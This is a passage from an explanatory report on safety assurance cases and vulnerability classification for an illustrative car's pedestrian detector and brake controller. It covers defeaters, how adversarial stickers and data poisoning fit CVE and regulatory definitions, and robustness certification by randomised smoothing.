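The second team's failure to find anything is good evidence only if the team would probably have found a missing hazard. A manufacturer can estimate how likely that is by having two teams work separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one team lists 40 causes of missed braking and the other lists 30, with 24 causes on both lists. The first team found 24 of the second team's 30 causes, or 80%. If it found the same share of all causes, about 50 exist. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing from both. The number missed is probably higher, because both teams find the obvious causes and may share blind spots.

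In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) make completeness part of the argument's logic. Assurance 2.0 is their stricter version of Claims-Argument-Evidence, with only five kinds of argument step. In each step, the smaller claims should together imply the larger one. If they do so only under some condition, a side-claim states that condition and needs its own support. For example, an engineer who splits a claim about the car into claims about the camera, the detector and the brake controller must also support a side-claim that no other part matters. An assessor who notices that the cable between the detector and the controller was left out can dispute that side-claim.

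A case meets the standard of Assurance 2.0 when the team behind it has dealt with every doubt it knows of and is confident that no credible new information would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a case indefeasible. Dealing with a doubt can mean accepting it. For example, designers may have good reasons to build a system that tolerates two simultaneous faults, although three could occur. They then estimate how likely three faults are and how much damage they would do, and record why they accept the remaining risk. The standard gives developers and assessors a point at which to stop, but people still have to judge what counts as "credible", so a careful team can meet the standard in good faith and still be wrong.

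### Defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish three kinds of defeater by what they challenge. The small case about the 0.2-second limit for starting full braking provides an example of each:

- A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think that a claim is false. In one test, braking started after 0.35 seconds.
- An undercutting defeater challenges the step from the evidence to the claim. The measurements are accurate, but the processor was running no other tasks at the time.
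- An undermining defeater challenges the evidence itself. The clock that timed the braking commands was running slow.

A defeater can start as a vague suspicion that something is wrong with a step in the argument. Somebody then investigates and records the result as a small argument of its own. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes the possible outcomes. If the investigation refutes the defeater, the original argument stands. If it sustains the defeater, the developers have to change the argument, the system or both, unless they can justify accepting the problem as a residual risk.

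While a defeater is open, their software tool marks as "unsupported" the challenged claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case. The label means only that the case does not currently give sufficient reason to believe the claim, which may still be true. They keep resolved defeaters in the case as commentary, because a later reader may well have the same doubt.

### Eliminative argument

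Some engineers organise the whole case around doubts. They start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason it might be, instead of supporting the claim that it is safe. The method goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists establish a theory by eliminating the reasons it could be false.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby explain the logic with the example of a newly installed electric light. In the positive version, the light works if the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. In the negative version, the light is faulty if the bulb, the switch or the wiring is faulty. Because the negative version joins its reasons with "or", sustaining any one of them shows that the light is faulty, and the electrician has to refute all three to show that it works.

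"If the bulb is faulty, the light is faulty" does not imply that a light with a good bulb works. Even after finding all three parts to be good, the electrician can conclude that the light works only if there is no fourth reason it could be faulty. An eliminative argument therefore depends on a complete list as much as a positive one does. Its advantage is psychological, since people who have to look for reasons why a system is unsafe may think of some they would otherwise miss.

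The example also includes a doubt that leads to a better claim. Somebody objects that all three parts may work today and fail next week. The bulb is a long-life LED, which refutes the objection for the bulb, but nobody has examined how long the switch and the wiring will last. The top claim is therefore unsupported. The paper concludes that the case should say what "works" means, including for how long and under what pattern of use.

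### Flaws in the system and flaws in the argument

A sustained defeater can reveal a flaw in the system, in the argument or in both. If the braking measurements came from an idle processor, the argument has a flaw, but the car may still be safe, and new measurements on a busy processor may show that it is. If they show that braking sometimes starts after 0.35 seconds, the car has a flaw too. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a defeater which requires a change to the system is more properly a hazard.

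Bishop and colleagues made a related distinction in their 2004 paper on assurance cases, recommending one tree of claims about the system and a separate one about the quality of the case. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, likewise pairs the safety argument with a separate confidence argument. The separation keeps each argument shorter and clearer, and makes it harder to treat better documentation as a fix for an unsafe car.

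### A fragment for the brake controller

The following invented fragment concerns only the brake controller, so it takes the detector's reports as given:

- Claim 1: when the detector reports a pedestrian and a collision is imminent, the brake controller commands full braking.
- Argument: the controller will do this if claims 2, 3 and 4 are true.
- Claim 2: the controller's program follows its specification. Evidence: a static analysis and 2,000 successful tests.
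- Claim 3: the car runs the program that the analysts examined. Evidence: a comparison of the installed program with the examined one.
- Claim 4: the detector's reports arrive intact. Evidence: a test in which a strong transmitter corrupted 5,000 reports and the controller rejected all of them.

A reviewer raises two defeaters. Defeater A is a rebutting defeater against claim 1: the specification requires the controller to delete stationary objects, so the car will not brake for a pedestrian who has stopped. Defeater B is an undercutting defeater against the evidence for claim 4: the transmitter corrupted the reports at random, so the test does not show that the controller would reject a forged report.

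To investigate defeater A, the engineers simulate a pedestrian who stops in front of the car, and the car hits her. The defeater is sustained, although claims 2, 3 and 4 are still true. The argument depended on an unstated assumption that the specification was right. In this case, both the argument and the car have a flaw.

For defeater B, the engineers check the design of the car's network and find that every report carries a serial number and a cryptographic code. The security team has already sent the controller 10,000 forged or repeated reports, and the controller accepted none of them. The safety team had considered this protection a security matter and left it out of its case. The flaw is therefore only in the argument, and the software does not need to change.

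The manufacturer could remove defeater A just by rewording claim 1 so that it applies only to a *moving* pedestrian. Every statement in the fragment would then be true, but the car would be as dangerous as before. When developers resolve a defeater by narrowing a claim or adding an assumption, an assessor should therefore check whether another part of the case covers what they excluded.

A proper repair changes the controller so that it keeps stationary pedestrians on its list:

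- Claim 1 stays the same.
- Argument: the controller will do this if claims 2, 3, 4 and 5 are true.
- Claim 2 stays the same, but the engineers repeat the analysis and the tests on the new program.
- Claim 3 stays the same, with a new comparison.
- Claim 4 now says that the reports arrive intact *and come from the detector*. The engineers add the security team's tests to the evidence.
- Claim 5 is new: the specification requires braking for every reported pedestrian with whom a collision is imminent, moving or not. Evidence: a review of every rule that deletes objects, and 3,000 simulated encounters, many with pedestrians who stop.

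The repair has consequences outside the fragment. If the detector mistakes a roadside poster for a person, the new controller may brake, whereas the old one would have ignored the detection. The manufacturer has to measure how often this happens before claiming that the car as a whole has become safer. Within the fragment, an intruder could still use the missing length check to alter the program in memory after the comparison, which would defeat claim 3.

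The team also has to record what it did. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that engineers usually document defeaters in an ad hoc and inconsistent way. They derived 16 criteria for a standard record from 46 papers and their own experience. For defeater A, the record would include who found the problem and in which software version, which part of the car it affects, how serious it is, what the engineers changed, what risk remains and when to review it again. They tried the format on two case studies but have not yet tested it with users. They also warn that undocumented reasoning makes it easier to game an audit and create false confidence.

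### Putting a number on confidence

An assessor can cautiously estimate how much confidence a case deserves as a whole by adding up the doubts about its supporting claims. If confidence is 98% in each of four claims and 95% in the side-claim that nothing else matters, the total doubt is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 5 = 13%, which leaves 87% confidence in the larger claim. In a case with 100 supporting claims, each at 99%, the doubts would add up to 100% and leave no confidence. This method assumes the worst about how the doubts combine, but it shows that a large case needs very strong evidence for its lowest-level claims.

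Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby use such numbers only to compare parts of a case and to decide where more work is worthwhile, not to decide whether to accept the case. This is sensible because the starting figures are personal judgements. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered an example in which the calculation produced a plausible figure, and seldom tested their technique in a controlled experiment or on past cases.

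Eliminative arguments allow a simpler measure, the number of identified doubts the team has eliminated, for example eight out of ten. This figure is not the probability that the system is safe, and a team can raise it by adding doubts that are easy to refute.

### Do assurance cases improve decisions?

There is very little evidence on whether assurance cases make systems safer. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) describe the evidence for the method's value as poor, although all three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated. The main study of effectiveness that they found relied entirely on published literature and interviews with practitioners. They regard reports of large projects that used safety cases successfully as little more than detailed anecdotes. The McMaster researchers' account of finding a vulnerability in Uptane is also an anecdote.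 It shows that writing a case can expose a flaw, but not that another method would have missed it. Goodenough and colleagues expected security cases to repay their cost, but acknowledged that hard evidence was still missing.

The lack of evidence does not show that assurance cases are useless. A controlled experiment would require companies to develop the same expensive system more than once, and few would pay for that. There is also little evidence for the main alternative, detailed standards. Graydon and Holloway observe in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that software in industries such as aviation has a good safety record, but that little is known about whether the standards are the reason.

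The most serious objection is that assurance cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that a car is safe will naturally collect reasons why it is. Leveson, who developed STPA, made this criticism in 2011, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider it credible. Hobbs (2015) says in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

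The best-known example is the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. According to MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and criticised a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The accident shows that a bad safety case can be worse than none, because people who believe that somebody has already demonstrated safety may stop looking for hazards, although one accident cannot show that safety cases do more harm than good on average.

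Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts that current practice suffers from confirmation bias, cases written after the fact and cases that are mere paperwork. He argues that a better process will help more than new notations or tools, and proposes a method in which developers look for ways the system may be unsafe. Defeaters serve the same purpose, and there are good reasons to expect them to help, but no controlled comparison has yet shown that they reduce confirmation bias. Their effect probably depends on who raises them. Developers who choose their own defeaters can choose ones they know how to answer, so at least some should come from people who gain nothing from the car's release.

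An assessor can look for signs of bias in the record of defeaters. If a team raised 60 doubts, refuted all of them and never changed the design, the design may be unusually good, but the team more likely avoided the difficult questions.

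## Deciding whether a flaw in a learned component is a vulnerability

The assurance argument for the brake controller assumed that the pedestrian detector's reports were correct. An argument for the whole car cannot make that assumption, so the manufacturer has to decide which of the detector's errors to treat as vulnerabilities. A single missed pedestrian is not enough to establish a vulnerability, because a detector can miss someone and still meet its statistical targets.

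### The CERT/CC note on misclassification

In March 2020, CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#425163, which covers all neural networks that classify inputs and are trained by gradient descent, the usual method. According to the note, an attacker who can influence such a network's inputs can make it give a wrong answer of the attacker's choice.

In training, developers look for the adjustable values θ that make the average error as small as possible:

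θ* = the θ that minimises E[ L( f(θ, x), y ) ]

Here x is an input such as an image, y is its correct label, and f(θ, x) is the network's answer. The loss L measures how wrong the answer is, and E is the average over all inputs. Finding the best values of θ usually takes too much computation, so developers settle for good enough ones. Gradient descent finds these by repeatedly calculating how a tiny change in each value would affect the loss, then adjusting all the values slightly to reduce it. An attacker can use the same kind of calculation to increase the loss by adjusting the image's pixels instead of θ.

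CERT/CC calls a trained network vulnerable if someone can find two inputs that differ by less than some amount ε but receive different labels. The definition does not specify ε, although for any image that a network classifies with a clear margin, some changes are too small to alter the label. It also does not require the two images to show the same thing. Even a perfect classifier has to change its answer somewhere between a pedestrian and a lamp post, so two nearly identical images on either side of that line will get different labels. A manufacturer that uses the definition should therefore state how large a change it considers and add the condition that a human would still see a pedestrian in the altered image.

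Real attackers also do not have to keep their changes small. Spring and colleagues point out that researchers mostly study small changes because these are easier to analyse mathematically. In one of the note's examples, a 2019 demonstration on a closed road course, stickers on the road made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes. Constructing an attack took anywhere from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers.

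CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, in which developers add manipulated examples to the training data, together with the usual layers of protection around the network. Adversarial training makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee that the network is free of the vulnerability.

### An identifier for the learning algorithm

The note has a CERT/CC number but no CVE identifier. Three of its four authors also worked on a 2020 paper by Spring and colleagues, which considers what would happen if flaws like this one received CVE identifiers. The paper's first thought experiment assigns an identifier to the learning algorithm.

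Treating flaws in learned components as vulnerabilities would hardly change how they are discovered, since researchers had already published more than 1,900 papers on attacks and defences since 2014. The difficulties begin with rating a flaw's severity. Under CVSS, analysts should assume a reasonable worst case, but an algorithm is not tied to a particular use that would limit what is reasonable. Spring and colleagues therefore arrive at the maximum score of 10.0, which would apply equally to a program that sorts holiday photographs and one that steers a car. They suspect the problem lies with CVSS. The published note shows a score of 0 only because nobody filled in the values.

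A second difficulty in analysis would be identifying the affected products. A security team that learns of a new flaw first checks whether it owns any. Inventories rarely list learning algorithms, suppliers may regard their choice of algorithm as a trade secret, and a simple scan is unlikely to reveal it. For the same reason, nobody would know which suppliers to warn. Many researchers in this field also publish attacks without warning anyone, whereas security teams normally expect suppliers to have time to prepare a repair.

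The process for handling vulnerabilities fails most clearly at repair, because there is no corrected version of gradient descent to install. Many organisations require their staff to fix every flaw that has a CVE identifier within a set time. If such a flaw had an identifier, staff could not comply, and the entry would stay open indefinitely. The system's owner could only add protections around the neural network, accept the risk or stop using the network.

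Spring and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the flaw qualified for an identifier under the CVE rules of 2020. It would get a single identifier for all products, because nobody knew how to train a network securely by gradient descent. They contrast this with rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic. Programmers know how to handle those safely, so each program that fails to do so gets its own identifier.

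Several CERT/CC analysts disagreed with this result and preferred to treat the flaw as a type of weakness. They argued that nobody owns gradient descent, that attackers can reach some networks much more easily than others, and that there is no real fix. The CWE list already had a suitable entry, CWE-1039, which describes an automated recognition mechanism with inadequate detection or handling of "adversarial input perturbations". The entry applies to the whole mechanism, so a car that checks its camera against a radar might not have the weakness even if an attacker can fool its detector.

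### An identifier for each trained model

The second thought experiment gives identifiers to individual trained models. Its example is a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides the wearer from two widely used object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. Spring and colleagues call the imaginary entry "CVE-tee".

A trained model suits an identifier better than an algorithm does, because it is a file with a version and may stay in use for years. The advice can also be more specific. An organisation that relies on one of these detectors could require people to wear a uniform, or switch to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to produce than a printed one. For the illustrative car, only infrared cameras are realistic, because a manufacturer can't tell pedestrians what to wear.

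Rating and repair would still be problems. Spring and colleagues expect most such entries to score above 9, again because CVSS assumes the worst case. Developers adapt published models for their own products, so tracing every descendant of a vulnerable model would take a lot of work. Since all trained models were vulnerable to an attacker who knew their defences, every released product with a learned component would have at least one open entry. Researchers might stop sharing their models in response.

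Retraining does not provide a normal repair either. If the manufacturer adds pictures of the T-shirt to the training set and releases a new detector that recognises its wearer, a list of affected versions could mark that detector as corrected. But the entry would describe only one demonstrated attack. The underlying weakness would remain, and an attacker could probably design another pattern that exploits it.

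### Frameworks, applications or models

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues against identifiers for models. According to NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, a model is a file of numbers, and the flaws that somebody can fix are in the software around it. An analyst should ask two questions before assigning an identifier to a model:

1. Has the model failed at its intended inference function (the calculation of an output from an input) in a way that violates a security property?
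2. Is the issue specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and correct it?

NVIDIA expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost all cases. If someone copies a model by sending it many queries, the fault lies with the service that allowed unlimited queries. If malicious code runs while a program loads a model file, the fault lies with the file format or the loading software. If a manipulated image gets the wrong label, the model has worked as trained, and the application should have detected the manipulation or limited its effects. The only exception is deliberate poisoning of the training data, which can leave a hidden, reproducible behaviour in a particular model.

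The second question is a good one, because an entry that tells users only that their network is like all other networks does not help them decide what to do. The first is harder to answer than NVIDIA suggests, because it depends on what "intended" means. A detector that overlooks a man with a sticker on his coat has carried out the calculation it learned in training, but the manufacturer intended it to find people. Avižienis and colleagues judge a system against the function people intended, and by that standard the detector has failed.

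NVIDIA compares a model to a database that carries out a harmful command because a careless application passed it on. This comparison works for an online service, which can check who sends queries and how many, but less well for a car, where anyone who walks in front of the camera supplies the input. The car's other software can still limit the damage, for instance by checking the camera against another sensor, but it cannot control access to the road.

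Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, agree with much of this description but draw a different conclusion. Their RAND report covers generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. They divide a system into parts, from the training data to the user interface, and identify 31 classes of vulnerability. Most of these differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws, and many can be only partly patched because they come from the data, the model's structure or its training objective. The researchers recommend managing some vulnerabilities as structural risks, through design safeguards and continuous monitoring, but they also want clear criteria for including AI vulnerabilities in the existing catalogues.

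Some of the 31 classes do not matter for a pedestrian detector, because it has no text prompt for an attacker to manipulate. But Alhajjar and colleagues consider the training data the riskiest part of the system overall, and the detector depends on that just as heavily.

People disagree about whether to catalogue flaws that nobody can fix mainly because they disagree about what a catalogue is for. An entry without a fix is clutter if the catalogue exists only to tell people what to repair, but the lack of a fix is no reason to leave a flaw out if the catalogue also gives people a common name for a known danger. The CVE Program took the second view in its 2024 rules, which recommend assigning an identifier whether or not a fix is available. This weakens the argument that a flaw in a model cannot have an identifier because nobody can fix it, but not the objection that an entry may apply equally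 to every model.

### The CVE Program's position

The 2024 rules also prohibited organisations from basing a decision solely on the type of technology, and named machine learning as an example. An organisation therefore could not accept or reject a report just because it concerned a model.

More specific guidance has been slow to appear. According to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (CVE Program, 2025), a working group on AI was still drafting the programme's position on 8 January. Two weeks later, the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey of the group's members on which cases deserved an identifier. By 1 October, the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products with AI. The group located most problems in applications rather than models, which is close to NVIDIA's view, and the Board asked for more precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities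 from weaknesses (CVE Program, 2025).

When the CVE Board discussed AI on 19 August 2026, it talked about companies that use AI to find flaws in other software (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2026). The playbook does not appear to have become a binding rule, so the general rules are the best guide to how the programme would treat a learned component.

One of these rules could exclude the sticker. Under the CVE Program's current version, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not be treated as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The rule also mentions techniques for blocking exploits, so it was probably written for products such as virus scanners. Read literally, though, it also covers a pedestrian detector, which is imperfect. The 2024 version gave the example of a product that explicitly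 claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so, and treated it as an exception. That exception might have covered a car whose manufacturer advertised pedestrian detection, but the current version omits the example.

The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 2 September report that the Board also plans to require a separate identifier for each vulnerability. This rule is easy to apply to two missing length checks, but it is unclear whether two printed patterns that hide a person from a detector exploit one vulnerability or two.

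### AI flaws in the published records

Flaws in models have been rare in the public catalogue. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that, as of September 2022, its authors knew of only one such entry in the National Vulnerability Database. The entry was for a Proofpoint spam filter that attackers could evade after building a copy of its model. There may have been at least one more, because Spring and colleagues mention a flaw in Apple's Face ID that the company corrected by improving its machine learning models.

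Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. He built a system of AI agents in which one part proposes a classification and another criticises it. The system sorted the records into three categories, and then matched those in the third to a list of attack types published by NIST:

| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
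|---|---|---|
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| Traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, such as software libraries | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI, meaning attacks on how a system learns or responds | 0.52% | 670 |

The numbers in the last column are calculated from the percentages and are sensitive to small classification errors. If the system misclassified one in 200 ordinary records as adversarial, that would produce about 630 entries, nearly as many as the category contains. The descriptions in CVE records are also often brief, and Maugeri recommends that future work use the full security notices as well.

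Even an accurate count would show only which flaws people report and which reports receive an identifier. If organisations follow NVIDIA's advice, a dangerous flaw in a model will not appear in the CVE catalogue. Suppliers' disclosure policies do not fill this gap. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that only 18% of 264 AI vendors explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities in theirs. An assessor should therefore give very little weight to a supplier's statement that its detector has no CVE entries.

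### Functional insufficiency

Many of a detector's dangerous errors involve no attacker. For such errors, the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 uses the term "functional insufficiency" to mean a limit of the specification or of the system's performance that can contribute to hazardous behaviour even when nothing is broken. A "triggering condition" is the circumstance in a driving situation that activates the insufficiency.

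For the illustrative car, the sequence could be as follows:

1. The detector performs poorly when there is little contrast between a person and the background. This is a functional insufficiency.
2. A man in a dark coat crosses the road at dusk. The coat and the light are the triggering conditions.
3. The detector does not report him, so the car does not brake, which is a hazard.
4. If the driver does not react in time either, there is an accident.

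Like a security vulnerability, a flaw that can make a car fail at dusk has no effect until something triggers it. But dusk comes every day regardless of anyone's intent, so engineers can estimate how often this triggering condition occurs.

Conventional software can have functional insufficiencies too. If the car's specification requires the brake controller to discard stationary objects, the specification is insufficient, and a pedestrian stopping in the road is the triggering condition. Engineers who notice the problem can find the rule and rewrite it. In the detector, no particular value represents "dark coats at dusk". The engineers can collect more images of such scenes and retrain the detector, but they have to test whether it has become worse at something else.

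ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. This approach suits a pedestrian detector better than searching for faulty code, because nobody has to locate the cause of an error inside the network. It is weakest for unknown scenarios, because nobody can list every combination of clothing, posture, weather and light.

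### The wording of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance "by exploiting system vulnerabilities".

The article also refers to "AI specific vulnerabilities" but does not define them. Instead, it lists what protective measures must address where appropriate:

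- manipulation of the training data (data poisoning)
- manipulation of pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)
- "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake"
- confidentiality attacks
- "model flaws"

The first four items involve an attacker, but the last, model flaws, does not have to. Poor detection at dusk fits more naturally under the requirements for accuracy and robustness, because the list is in a paragraph about cybersecurity, though a lawyer could argue that it is a model flaw. Unlike NVIDIA's position, the Act treats susceptibility to manipulated inputs as a vulnerability of the AI system, even if the model does exactly what its training produced. This does not mean that each model needs a CVE identifier, because a legal duty to protect a system is separate from how to catalogue its flaws.

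The original text applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A company should check the current consolidated text before relying on either set of dates.

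Most of the Act does not apply directly to vehicles that need EU type approval. The Commission must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules for vehicles. The manufacturer of the illustrative car can therefore use Article 15 as an indication of what regulators will expect, but its direct obligations come from vehicle law.

### Four flaws in the detector

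Four invented flaws show how much depends on the definition:

- **A memory error in the inference library.** This library is the conventional program that runs the detector's calculations. It does not check the size of a model file, so somebody who gets a malformed file into an update can overwrite part of the computer's memory.
- **A sticker that hides a pedestrian.** An attacker has designed a pattern that makes the detector overlook anyone who wears it.
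- **Poor detection at dusk.** The detector often misses people in dark clothing when the light is low.
- **Poisoned training images.** Somebody with access to the training data removed the marks from every person wearing a yellow badge. The detector has learned to ignore people with such badges.

The table treats the sticker and the poisoning as deliberate. "Possibly" means that the text leaves the decision to judgement.

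| Definition or position | Memory error | Sticker | Dusk | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No: a fault, but ordinary use activates it | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| CVE Program | Yes | Possibly, but the rule on imperfect detection may exclude it | No | Possibly, as a product modified to become malicious |
| NVIDIA | Yes, in the library | Not in the model, possibly in the application | No | Possibly, as the one exception |
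| ISO/SAE | Yes | Yes | A weakness, and a vulnerability if an attacker could make use of it | Yes |
| ISO/IEC | Yes | Yes | Yes: a safety hazard | Yes |
| ISO 21448 | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | A functional insufficiency | Outside its scope |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | Yes | Possibly, as a model flaw | Yes |

The memory error is the only flaw that clearly counts as a vulnerability under all the security definitions. It is an ordinary programming mistake in a product with an owner, a version number and a possible correction. Spring and colleagues note that the existing system can already handle such flaws, citing a buffer overflow in the machine learning library TensorFlow that has a CVE identifier.

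In the sticker example, the dispute is mostly about where the flaw is. CERT/CC places it in the learning algorithm and NVIDIA places it in the application, while in the second thought experiment it is in the trained model. A security team needs to know the flaw's location to decide who should act. The location makes little difference to the car's safety, because the car does not brake in any of the three cases.

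The sticker's classification also depends on intent. If a fashion company happened to sell a coat with a pattern that had the same effect, its customers would not be attacking anyone. The pattern would therefore be a triggering condition under ISO 21448, even though the image and the detector's error would be the same. Similarly, the people who labeled the training images might have accidentally missed everyone with a yellow badge. The detector would then behave exactly as if someone had poisoned the data, even though there was no attacker.

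The dusk flaw may well hurt more people than the other three, because it needs no attacker and the conditions that trigger it are common. A supplier that uses the CVE definition would not count it as a vulnerability, so the manufacturer has to ask separately for known functional insufficiencies and their triggering conditions.

All four flaws are vulnerabilities under the manufacturer's working definition for the emergency braking, which does not require an attacker. But the manufacturer has to count them differently. Retraining a detector can affect many errors at once, so it is more practical to make one entry for each condition under which detection falls below the requirement than one for each correction. An entry for the dusk flaw would name the detector version, the range of light, the type of clothing and the distance. It would also record how often the detector misses people under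 these conditions, which the manufacturer has to measure.

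## Measuring the vulnerability of a learned component

An entry such as "poor detection at dusk" helps an assessor only if the manufacturer can say how often the detector misses people under those conditions. A frequency is not enough for a sticker that hides its wearer from the detector, because an attacker decides when to use the sticker. Engineers therefore also measure how much an image must change before the detector's output changes, and whether a wrong output makes the car do something dangerous. A detector can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

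### Robustness to small changes

A classifier is robust at an image x within distance r if every image within that distance gets the same label:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Here f is the trained network and ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two images. The network receives each image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L∞ distance is the largest single change. If someone changes 100 of the numbers by 0.1 each, the L2 distance is 1 and the L∞ distance is 0.1.

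Robustness does not imply correctness. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every image, which is perfectly robust and useless. A pedestrian detector that never reports anyone would be just as robust. A safety claim also requires the label that stays constant to be correct, a stricter property that Dong and colleagues call astuteness.

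### Attacks and certificates

To test robustness by attack, an engineer starts with one image and searches for a similar one that the network labels differently, usually with a gradient calculation. If the search succeeds, the network is not robust at the original image. If it fails, a better search might still succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

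A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no image within distance r gets a different label, so it also rules out attacks not yet invented. Exact methods can always determine whether a harmful change exists, but in 2019 they worked only for networks of moderate size. Conservative methods handle larger networks but sometimes fail to produce a certificate even though no harmful change exists, so the lack of a certificate doesn't prove a vulnerability.

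Used together, the two kinds of test give a range for the detector's real limit. If an engineer can certify an image up to a distance of 0.3 and finds a successful attack at 1.1, the limit for that image lies between those distances.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides certificates for networks of any size. It applies to classifiers, so suppose the network only has to decide whether one part of the camera image shows a pedestrian. The procedure has four steps:

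1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on all the copies and count the labels.
3. Take the most common label as the answer.
4. Calculate the certified radius from the size of the majority:

radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB is the probability that it gets the second most common. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64, so no change to the input with an L2 distance below 0.64 can alter the answer.

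The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the cloud moves slightly, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues showed that, with two labels, the share of the moved cloud that keeps the original label is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − distance/σ) in the worst case. At a distance of 0.64, this is Φ(1.28 − 1.28) = 0.5, the point at which the original label could lose its majority.

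Engineers have to estimate pA from a limited number of copies, which also limits the radius. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, an engineer can claim with 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 0.99993. With σ at 0.5, the radius is then 1.9, the largest that 100,000 copies can certify at that confidence level.

More noise increases the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of test images, using a classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered images. Within a distance of 3, they certified only 12%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%. Newer networks may well improve on these 2019 figures, but they face the same trade-off.

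An assessor should also check which program the certificate covers, since it applies to the network together with the voting procedure. With 1,000 noisy copies for each of 20 camera frames a second, the car would have to run the network 20,000 times a second. If a manufacturer certifies the voting version in the laboratory but installs the plain network because it is faster, the certificate does not cover the software in the car.

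### Are the certified distances realistic?

Suppose the sticker covers 20 by 20 pixels of the camera image, or 1,200 numbers across three colour channels. If each number changes by 0.5, the L2 distance is 0.5 × √1200 = 17.3. This is 27 times the certified radius of 0.64, so the certificate does not cover the sticker. A distance of 0.64 spread evenly over the same patch would change each number by only about 0.018, which a person would hardly notice. Certifying a radius of 17.3 would require noise with σ of about 4.5 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1, even with 100,000 unanimous copies, and nobody could recognise a pedestrian in an image that noisy.

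The objection that researchers study small changes for mathematical convenience applies here too, and a theorem by Cohen and colleagues supports it. If an engineer knows only pA and pB, this method can exclude exactly the changes within a certain L2 distance. The shape of the guarantee depends on the type of noise, not on anything about roads.

Practitioners have similar doubts. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of methods for testing automated driving, describes a test that alters pixels across several video frames to cause steering and acceleration errors. The review reports that practitioners accepted that the test worked in simulation but questioned whether the altered images were physically meaningful. They did not have this doubt about clothing that blends into the background, which matched problems they were already investigating.

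Supporters of small distances can reply that errors within them are unambiguous, because such a small change to an image almost certainly leaves the right answer the same. Dong and colleagues cite a finding that images of different kinds of object are far apart in real datasets. Half the smallest separation between kinds was usually three to seven times the distance that robustness studies commonly use.

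Another reply is that a failure within a small distance is also a failure within every larger one, so a detector that changes its answer within 0.1 cannot be robust within 17.3. The objection therefore weakens evidence of robustness much more than evidence of vulnerability. Researchers may also find certificates for other kinds of change by using other types of noise, as Cohen and colleagues expected.

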